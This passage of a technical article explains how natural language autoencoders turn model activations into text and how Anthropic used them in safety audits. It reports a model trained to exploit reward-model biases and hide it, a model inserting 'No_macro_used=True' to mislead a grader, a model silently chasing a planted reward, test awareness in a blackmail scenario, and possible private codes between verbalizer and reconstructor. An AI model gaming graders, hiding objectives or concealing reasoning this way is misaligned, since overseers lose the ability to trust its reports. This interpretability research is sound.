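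| CycleCap | Frozen | Pretrained captioner, KL penalty | Fluent captions |
| CycleGAN | Trained with the first generator | Discriminator | Realistic maps with hidden detail |

The results from the image systems fit the simple explanation that a frozen decoder preserves the ordinary meanings of words and a language prior preserves grammar. De-Diffusion, which had only the frozen decoder, produces recognizable words in a strange order, while CycleCap, which had both, produces good English.

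LQAE and De-Diffusion differ in more than their decoders, so comparing them doesn't isolate the decoder's effect. For example, De-Diffusion's image network had already learned from captioned pictures, so Wei and colleagues also trained a version whose image network started from random weights. With five classes and one labelled example of each, PaLM 2-L classified 72.2% of images correctly from this version's text, compared with 97.0% from the standard version's. The best comparable figure for LQAE was 45.9%, although that test used GPT-3.5 as the classifier and repeated each example five times. The pretrained image network clearly helped De-Diffusion, but its frozen decoder probably accounts for much of the difference from LQAE.

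A small experiment by the same team gives cleaner evidence. The code was a single number from 0 to 999, and the frozen decoder was an image generator that had learned to draw the 1,000 ImageNet classes from their numbers. The encoder started from random weights and never saw a label. After training on reconstruction alone, it gave 47.7% of images the correct class number. If the decoder had been trained from scratch with the encoder, nothing would have tied a number to its official class, and the expected accuracy would be about 0.1%. The codes had human meaning because the decoder had already learned from labels.

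The sentence systems fit less well, because their decoders learned together with their compressors, yet the words mostly kept their ordinary meanings. A language prior can't fully explain this, since fluency alone did not preserve meaning in the translation game where language drift occurred. The sentence systems also had other links between the code and the input. Miao and Blunsom's compressor copied words from the source and learned from real headlines. SEQ3 used a topic loss, and its compressor and decoder shared one set of word vectors. LQAE had no such link between words and pictures.

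The strength of the prior and the decoder's starting point also matter. RoBERTa's fluency term was so weak that LQAE hardly counts as having a prior. A decoder can also start with ordinary English and keep learning, as in that game. NLAs, such as those in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), belong to this intermediate group because both halves keep learning after the warm start. None of the image or sentence studies trained the same system with its pretrained decoder both frozen and unfrozen, so they don't show how much protection an NLA loses by updating its reconstructor.

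## How natural language autoencoders are trained

Like the earlier sentence autoencoders, an NLA has a code made of words, two halves that are trained together, and a KL penalty that keeps the text close to what a reference model would write. But the sentence autoencoders started from text that already contained suitable words. An NLA starts from an activation, which is a list of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what a correct description of it would be.

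### From an activation to text

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. Anthropic explains that the target model itself stays frozen and only supplies the activations.

A language model looks up each token of its prompt in a table to get a vector called an embedding, and these embeddings enter the first layer. An activation from the residual stream has as many entries as an embedding, so it can take the place of one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a fixed prompt to address the verbalizer as "a meticulous AI researcher" and ask it for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes its explanation like any language model, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it predicts.

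Before inserting the activation, the team rescales it to length one and multiplies it by a constant. In the open-model NLAs, this makes it much longer than an ordinary embedding. The team suspects, but has not studied closely, that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. The verbalizer is quite sensitive to the constant. As a rule of thumb, the team chooses one that makes the vector longer than about 75% of the activations at the layer it came from. In informal tests, a learned transformation worked slightly better than the constant.

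Each NLA reads a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the target model. For example, the released NLAs read layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). An NLA can therefore miss information that the model represents only at other layers.

### From text back to an activation

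The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, because it has to predict a vector from that layer. This makes it smaller than the verbalizer. *NLA Models*, kitft's online collection of released NLAs, lists 47 billion parameters for the Llama model's reconstructor and 71 billion for its verbalizer.

The reconstructor reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to be summarized. Its internal state at the last token of this prompt, s, is the starting point for the prediction. But s comes from reading a description, while the original activation comes from reading the text itself. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the two kinds of state lie in different regions of the same space. A learned affine map, which multiplies s by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, carries one region into the other:

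predicted activation = W × s + b

The loss is the squared error between the predicted and original activations. Since both have length one, it equals 2 − 2 × (cosine of the angle between them). It is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite.

### One training step

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because a small change to its weights slightly changes the vector it predicts. The verbalizer writes words, so it learns by trial and error, like Miao and Blunsom's sentence compressor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizers in their open-model NLAs with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

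1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor predicts an activation from each one. The reward for an explanation is minus its squared error.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each explanation's advantage.
4. Training makes every token of an explanation more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.
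5. At the same time, the reconstructor takes one regression step to reduce its error on the same explanations.

Some activations are harder to describe than others, so an error of 0.3 may be excellent for one and poor for another. Comparing explanations within a group, all of the same activation, corrects for this difference.

The example below uses invented numbers and vectors with two entries instead of thousands. The target model processes a report on a greyhound race, producing the activation (0.6, 0.8).

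| Explanation | Predicted activation | Squared error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Report on a greyhound race" | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.08 | +0.95 |
| "Report on a whippet race" | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.13 | +0.78 |
| "Sports report" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| "Sourdough recipe" | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | −1.57 |

The first two explanations have errors below the average of 0.35, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write them when it receives this activation. The second is false, but it leads to a better prediction than "Sports report", which is true but vague. As with REINFORCE, a useless phrase in a low-error explanation gets the same credit as the rest, and only comparisons over many groups can correct this.

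The regression step might move the prediction for the first explanation from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.77, 0.64), reducing its error from 0.08 to about 0.05. It also moves the prediction for "Sourdough recipe" towards the greyhound activation, because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. This normally does little harm, since the verbalizer writes about sourdough much more often when the text is about sourdough. But if it regularly wrote "sourdough" for greyhounds, the reconstructor would learn to associate the word with greyhound activations too.

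Real training repeats this on a much larger scale. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed the recipe on Qwen3-8B, using 256 activations per step and eight explanations of each, or slightly more than a million explanations over 500 steps.

### The warm start

A verbalizer that begins as an unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding. The reconstructor would then have nothing useful to learn from. The warm start is meant to prevent this.

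Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They gave each shortened passage to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it for the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from Claude's answer.

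These answers are called summaries, but the prompt tells Claude to focus on what the language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. It suggests types of feature, such as genre, unfinished syntax and the direction of an argument, and the last feature must describe the very end of the passage. One passage, about a political purge in Korea, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's answer described a formal historical chronicle, predicted an account of a cabinet meeting, and ended by noting that the text first had to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty".

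Claude saw only the passage, not the activation, so its answers are informed guesses about the target model's internal state. The team acknowledges that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. To limit them, the team mostly used ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, reasoning that Claude would assume less about a model that was just predicting text than about an assistant with a personality.

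The warm start probably also affects accuracy. Claude's answer may mention a name or phrase that the activation at the last token no longer encodes. The verbalizer is still trained to write such details, so it can at best guess something that fits. This may teach it to include specific details even when they can't be recovered from the activation.

The examples also strongly influence the form of the finished explanations. Claude wrote the examples as short paragraphs with topic headings, and the trained NLAs kept this format. In the experiments on Qwen3-8B, a different Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote the examples and listed only two or three features. The sample explanations from that NLA have three paragraphs, the last of which begins "Final token". The squared error does not favour this layout over others that carry the same information.

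### Does anything reward readability?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires an explanation to be readable, or even to have any relation in meaning to the activation. This is correct for the squared error, as the recoding argument showed. But the squared error is only part of the training. The verbalizer first learns to imitate English written by Claude, and its goal in the second stage is roughly to maximize

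−(squared error) − β × KL(verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, as the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible outcomes. In practice, training estimates it from the tokens the model actually writes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the verbalizer gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the token is part of a garbled string, the reference model might give it a probability of one in a million, and the token adds log(500,000), or about 13.1, to the estimate. If the token is a false but fitting name to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.1, the token adds only log(5), or about 1.6. The reference model writes readable English, so a verbalizer that does the same gets a better total score, even though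 the penalty doesn't measure readability directly.

The word "unsupervised" in the paper's title is therefore accurate only in the sense that nobody had to label activations with their true meanings. Another language model still supplied many examples of what an explanation should look like.

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. These runs are direct evidence that an NLA can get better at reconstruction while its text gets less readable, and they led the team to introduce the warm start. The evidence is informal, so we can't tell from it how often such runs occur or how much a stronger penalty would have helped. A penalty for leaving the starting point probably can't replace the warm start, because an untrained verbalizer starts out producing nonsense.

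Later runs have not collapsed in this way, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough training pressure, NLAs would probably develop a code that people can't read. Fluent text can also be wrong. An NLA given a warm start on false explanations still makes mostly false claims after training.

Even the exact form of the reward can affect the writing. The original recipe used the logarithm of the error because Gemma-3-27B produced a few activations that were far longer than the rest, and these caused huge errors. The team later rescaled every activation to length one, so the logarithm was no longer needed for this, but it stayed in the recipe.

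In the greyhound example, using −log(error) as the reward raises the difference between the advantages of the greyhound and whippet explanations from 0.17 to 0.52. The logarithm magnifies small differences between explanations that are already good, so training pushes the verbalizer to make small improvements.

In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered scores on tests related to written reasoning. But at the same FVE, the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent. The logarithm may have rewarded adding detail even when it made the sentences worse, though the experiments didn't test this. The results suggest that two NLAs with equal reconstruction quality can differ in readability because of a technical choice unrelated to language.

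### How reconstruction improves, and at what cost

The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount.

An independent run shows the same pattern in more detail. The developer ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, recorded the FVE on activations not used in training:

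| Training step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.530 | 0.657 | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.755 |

More than half of the improvement in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) came in the first ten steps. After that, each doubling of the number of steps added between 0.014 and 0.023, and the FVE levelled off at about 0.78 after 800 steps. The starting value is higher than Anthropic's, but ceselder warns against comparing FVE across target models, because the error from always guessing the mean activation differs between them.

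A perfect score would be surprising because the explanation is such a narrow bottleneck. An activation of this Qwen model has 5,120 entries, and the run penalized explanations longer than 192 tokens. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, each token can carry at most 17.9 bits, so a 192-token explanation can carry at most about 3,400 bits, or 0.7 bits per activation entry. Readable English carries much less.

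The explanations in Anthropic's NLAs stay under 500 tokens. Anthropic trained the NLAs on activations from longer texts, so the verbalizer could quote the parts that help reconstruction most, but not the whole text.

Training takes a lot of computation because it updates two large language models and generates many explanations. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The run by ceselder took about 440 seconds per step on six newer B200 processors, so 800 steps would take about four days.

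Using a trained NLA is also slow. It generates up to about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript could take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical for much longer transcripts, and apply NLAs to selected parts instead.

Developers don't always need to train a new NLA when they modify the target model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs trained on an original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. Reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the four models they tested.

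### Chalnev's independent version

The basic idea predates Anthropic's system. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the proposal in their acknowledgements, and Roger advised them early in the project. While preparing their paper, they learned that Slava Chalnev had independently built a closely related system, the Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracle.

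Chalnev's system explained activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens. It also had a warm start, followed by 4,000 steps of GRPO with four explanations per activation. In the warm start, the verbalizer learned from about 50,000 examples of two tasks: answering questions about a model's behaviour and predicting the words around an activation. It did not learn from another model's explanations.

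Chalnev also used a different KL penalty. Its reference was the original Qwen model, given only the generated text without the prompt or the activation, so it measured how probable the text was as ordinary writing. Anthropic's reference also receives the activation, so it may already give a high probability to an unusual word that fits. Chalnev's penalizes such a word more if it is rare in general, even when it is correct.

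In the resulting explanations, the verbalizer mostly guessed at the surrounding text instead of describing it. For example, one source text was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the word "She", the verbalizer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. This was correct that a female character was giving away a number of objects, but wrong about the character and the objects. At full stops, the verbalizer often produced something closer to a summary of the preceding sentence.

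To check the round trip, Chalnev generated explanations for 1,000 activations and turned each explanation back into a vector. The correct activation was the nearest of the 1,000 to that vector 95.7% of the time, and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. So the explanations contained enough information to tell the activations apart. As Chalnev noted, this doesn't show that they were good descriptions, because a private code could do equally well.

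The other tests measured what a reader could learn from the explanations. GPT-5 read them and answered a yes-or-no question about the source. Chalnev compared its answers with those of linear probes, simple classifiers trained with labels to answer one question directly from the activation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for activations at the last token. Guessing would give about 50%.

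| Question | Linear probe | Explanation read by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| What is the gender of the person in a biography? | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language is it? | 99.5 | 50.7 |
| Which language is it? (system also trained on multilingual text) | 99.5 | 78.5 |

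The probes did better on every question. They had the advantage of being trained on the exact question, while the verbalizer had to write a general description without knowing what GPT-5 would be asked. The result for language was near chance at least partly because the first version was trained only on English text. Even so, the activations clearly contained information that was missing from the explanations.

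Chalnev found a similar gap in arithmetic by taking the activation at the end of an expression such as "4 * 7 =" and looking for the answer in the explanation. The explanation included the answer for 46% of problems with one-digit answers but for none with two- or three-digit answers. The verbalizer tended to write numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15 regardless of the problem. For two-digit answers, the explanation contained the correct first digit 52% of the time, whereas a linear probe could read that digit from the activation every time.

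Even a correct answer in the text would not have shown that the target model had computed it. If the verbalizer can work out from the activation that the problem was 4 × 7, it can do the multiplication itself and write 28. Anthropic's verbalizer could do this too.

Chalnev suspected that the second stage reinforces whatever the verbalizer does at the start. The reconstructor would then learn to use whichever the verbalizer first produced, descriptions of the text or guesses at it. The later experiments with Anthropic's recipe on the same model, Qwen3-8B, fit this suggestion. After a warm start on examples written by Claude, the verbalizer described genre, purpose and the likely continuation, much as the examples did. These experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of a later layer, so the warm start may not be the only reason the verbalizer produced descriptions.

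Details in the explanations remained unreliable. One source text was an announcement for a Korean language event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The explanation correctly described an event promoting Korean language and culture, but placed it at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

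## What the Claude experiments found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a broader set of tests than Chalnev's, on NLAs for three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All three NLAs read a layer at the usual depth and had the same training data. The number of training steps and the computation per step differed, so the results are separate demonstrations and don't show how the method changes with model size.

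### Five evaluations with known answers

Researchers have no complete list of what an activation encodes, but they can sometimes predict part of it. If a conversation makes it obvious that the user is a nurse, the model's activations probably encode that as it prepares a reply. The team built five evaluations around such predictable facts and had a language model grade whether the explanations revealed them. Some facts were traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. In another evaluation, the fact was why an assistant had deliberately given a poor answer to a dangerous question.

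Scores rose along with FVE for all three NLAs, so in these runs better reconstruction went with more informative text. Some gains were small. On the classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%, so most of what the grader needed was apparently in the text before reconstruction training began. The team suggests that the activation may lack the rest of the information, the evaluation may be noisy, or some information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer.

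The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five evaluations. The target models differ too much for this to mean much, though it is another reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

The team points out that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations. A verbalizer that copied the relevant sentences probably would too. The scores are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that an explanation contains anything beyond the input.

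The team also tested whether reconstruction training teaches a verbalizer to read activations in general. They took versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training and taught each to answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text was in. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had no earlier practice with activations. More reconstruction training did not reliably help, and the version taken right after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Earlier practice at reproducing up to 50 tokens of the text before the activation, which takes less compute, often worked about as well. Rewording the questions changed the scores by about 10% in either direction, so small differences between versions mean little.

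### Looking for a private code

The verbalizer could encode information in its phrasing that the reconstructor can use but that a grader reading the explanation as ordinary English would miss. To check for this, the team rewrote explanations in several ways, gave the new versions to the reconstructor and measured how much the FVE fell. If the reconstructor relied on particular words or paragraph order, even a rewrite that kept the meaning would lower the FVE.

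| Change to the explanation | What is lost | Fall in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bullet points | Order | Small |
| Paraphrasing | Exact wording | Small |
| Translating into French | Every English word | Small |
| Rewriting for coherence | Contradictory claims | Substantial |
| Summarizing in two or three sentences | Much of the detail | Substantial |

The small losses did not grow over training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on spelling, punctuation or choice of synonyms, because little of that would survive translation into French.

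However, the test could miss a consistent change in what words mean. Suppose the verbalizer had come to write "bread" for greyhounds. A translator would turn this into the French "pain", and a reconstructor built from a multilingual model could probably still decode it as greyhounds, leaving the FVE almost unchanged. The test would also miss a code made of true statements, like the agents' "Mike has a hat" in the cartoon game, because a paraphrase changes the sentence but not which fact is mentioned.

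The two substantial losses are harder to interpret. Both rewrites remove content, so the FVE should fall even if there is no private code, and the team does not count these losses as clear evidence of one. It still seems odd that contradictory claims would help the reconstructor, but the squared error may explain it. If the verbalizer can't determine which of two universities a text is about, naming both may lead the reconstructor to predict something in between, which has a lower average error than predicting either one. Readers would then do better to treat contradictory details as alternative guesses than as a description of the text. The losses from these two rewrites may also have grown late in training, so a private code that develops slowly remains possible.

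### Writing quality and false claims

The writing quality of the explanations declined steadily over training in all three NLAs, which did not surprise the team. False claims about the source text were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat. An NLA can therefore become more informative without becoming more trustworthy, if it makes more claims but about the same share of them are false.

The team also checked the explanations against SAE features and generally found strong agreement. But SAE features tend to capture broad concepts, while the explanations make more specific claims. A feature for Korean history, for example, would be equally consistent with a claim that named the right king or the wrong one.

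To examine false claims more closely, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text of the kind used to train language models. Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, judged whether the source text supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were. It made some mistakes but was generally reliable.

The source texts supported the NLA's thematic claims more often than its specific details, and even its false claims were usually related to the subject. For one text about Korean historical records, one thematic claim was that the content concerned records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim named a historical figure, Jungjong, and the most specific claims gave details such as supposed quotations. The NLA wrongly claimed that the text referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. Someone who knew only the text's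 subject might well have guessed that title.

The team then looked for ways to identify true claims without the source. They deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The differences were noisy for individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

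Claims that recurred across explanations were also more likely to be true. The team generated an explanation for each of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final explanation appeared in the previous nine. Anthropic's researchers therefore give more weight to a claim that they see at several positions.

Both tests may partly measure how general a claim is. The subject of a passage stays the same from one token to the next, and it probably affects more of the activation than a single name does. A thematic claim would therefore tend to recur, and deleting it would tend to worsen the reconstruction, largely regardless of whether the claim is accurate. Thematic claims are also the most likely to be true, so a reader who already discounts names and quotations may learn less from the two tests than the averages suggest.

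These results all concern claims about the source text, not about what the model is doing with it. Some of the claims that researchers can check are false, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that are uncheckable.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Interventions on the target model provide a more direct test. The team used the couplet about the carrot, where the explanation mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 did. If the explanation described something the model was using to choose its rhyme, changing the explanation should change the rhyme in a predictable way.

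1. The team edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout.
2. The reconstructor predicted one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one.
3. The team subtracted the first prediction from the second. The invented white jacket appeared in both texts, so its effect should largely have cancelled out.
4. They rescaled this difference to a chosen fraction, α, of the length of the model's real activation.
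5. They added the result to the activation at the end of the line and let Opus 4.6 finish the couplet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictions are (0.8, 0.6) for the rabbit text and (0.6, 0.8) for the mouse text. The difference is (−0.2, 0.2). If the real activation has a length of 10 and α is 0.5, the team would scale the difference to a length of 5, or about (−3.5, 3.5), before adding it.

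With α at 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One couplet continued "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit evidently did not give the model a complete new plan, since it succeeded only about 50% of the time and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The team also tried replacing the activation with the one predicted from the edited text. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier Anthropic research had located the planning. Perhaps the Opus 4.6 NLA read the wrong layer, or the plan was spread over several tokens. Unlike adding a vector, replacement also discards everything the explanation leaves out.

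The edit can detect the kind of private code that paraphrasing misses. If training had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", the reconstructor would have processed the edited text as text about rabbits, and the edit would have pushed Opus 4.6 towards "rabbit". The result suggests these words kept their ordinary meanings.

It is weaker evidence that the original explanation described a plan. The team acknowledges that the added vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had been planning.

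### From reward to penalty

The next edit avoided this problem because the words it changed did not include the possible answers. In a setting adapted from earlier research, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while a formula in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA explanations did mention the reward, described the situation as a possible alignment test, and included both odd and even numbers as options.

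The team changed every "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at the end of the formula. They built a vector from the difference as before, averaged it over five explanations, and added it to the activation at that one token. They repeated the procedure ten times. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the model.

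Because the edit added the idea of a penalty but no particular number, the result is better evidence that the explanation captured information Opus 4.6 used before it chose an answer. It also makes it unlikely that the verbalizer and reconstructor had privately swapped the meanings of "reward" and "penalty" in this case, since the edit should not then have made odd numbers more common.

Changing the size of the reward in the formula changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and the result did not replicate on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to developers. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about how Opus 4.6 normally responds to rewards, but matters less for judging whether the edited words had their usual meaning.

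### Explanations that led to other evidence

Two investigations from the safety audit of Opus 4.6 compared explanations with evidence from outside the NLA. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model began writing in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

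The team counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five such conversations, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Mentions of the answer's language appeared well before the answer, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. The training data thus supported a clue in the explanations that was not obvious from the conversations.

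In the other investigation, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had then gone back to its own answer.

A second method, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the model relied more on this early answer than on the tool's result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the conflicting answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The second method doesn't settle whether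 that interpretation is right.

### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

Developers often test models in staged situations, and the results are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognizes the test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

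The team could not directly observe what the model suspected, so they changed the circumstances in three ways that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations.

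- They compared evaluations with real use. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested by adding or subtracting a vector at every layer. The rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they sampled this way.
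- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. The rate was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The results are consistent with each other, but a verbalizer that only described the prompt could produce some of them. A rewritten prompt has fewer signs of an exam, so a description of it would also mention exams less often. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so it better shows whether the NLA can read the idea of a test from an activation. However, the researchers put that idea there, so this doesn't show that the model would have had it without steering.

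The NLA measurement showed a different weakness in the blackmail scenario. It detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. A sample of fifty tokens out of several thousand can easily miss one remark, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A rate of 26% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 26% chance of a test, and the team recommends using the rates only to compare conditions.

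### The hidden-objective audit

The last experiment tested whether explanations help someone find out what is wrong with a model. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited such biases.

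According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an explanation that mentioned known reward model biases. SAEs trained on the same generic text as the NLA revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs did not help auditors find noticeably more habits.

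The grading may have favoured NLAs slightly. An earlier set of grading rules had undervalued reports that used evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an NLA supplies, so the team changed the rules to give credit for it. They finalised the new rules after comparing the grader's judgments of 22 reports with their own.

Some explanations named the invented Oxford study, although the NLA's training text did not include the documents about it. But both halves of this NLA started as copies of the altered Haiku model, which had already been trained on those documents. The verbalizer might have picked up a hint in the activation and filled in the rest from what it had learned from the documents. The explanation would still be very useful to an auditor, but it would be a less faithful description of that activation. A similar doubt applies to the Russian case, because Anthropic usually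 starts its NLAs from early versions of the Claude models they explain.

The choice of layer also affected what the explanations mentioned. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at the usual two-thirds depth mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know which layer to read might therefore get accurate explanations and still miss the connection to reward models.

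### How the team explains its results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the training "surprisingly effective", given that it could have failed, for example if the verbalizer had developed a private code. They think this hasn't happened so far because of the warm start and because language models already have some ability to describe their own activations.

The verbalizer might also have learned to restate the source text, which the team calls input inversion and others call text inversion. It does this to some extent, and its explanations sometimes quote whole sentences correctly. But the length limit prevents it from copying everything, and the team suggests that describing the model's internal processing may then help reconstruction more than quoting does. This is plausible, but the experiments did not compare the two directly, and a good summary of the text might help just as much.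 The team thinks this failure, like a private code, could still appear with enough optimization.

Because the rate of false claims stayed flat, the team doubts that reconstruction training directly encourages confabulation. They are also puzzled that the rate didn't fall. True claims help reconstruction more than false ones, so further training might be expected to replace the false ones.

Their other concerns would apply even to an explanation that is fluent and looks accurate. As in Chalnev's arithmetic test, the verbalizer can add inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes, and nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which sentence. SAEs and simple linear classifiers have much less capacity to add unsupported information. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad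 behaviour, even though other methods can detect it.

### NLAs in Anthropic's audits during 2026

Anthropic's researchers treat NLA explanations mainly as a source of hypotheses, which they try to confirm by other means. They used NLAs in the audit of Opus 4.6 and also before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts for automating steps in a program. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The explanations described this as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had not written that it was trying to mislead anyone.

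Concern about unwritten reasoning has grown since then. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which covers the model's safety tests, described significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words. By December, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had moved much of its effort from long-term research to immediate safety work, including monitoring models' activations and investigating incidents of models behaving badly. One reason for the shift is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

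NLAs are better suited to investigation than to monitoring because they are too slow to keep up with everything a model processes, as a monitor must. An investigator can choose a few dozen tokens around the moment when the model did something wrong.

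## Autoencoders started from false explanations

The NLAs for Claude models were all warm-started on another model's best guesses about what a language model was thinking. If some of those guesses are wrong, reconstruction training might correct or preserve the errors. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start and almost nothing else in the recipe.

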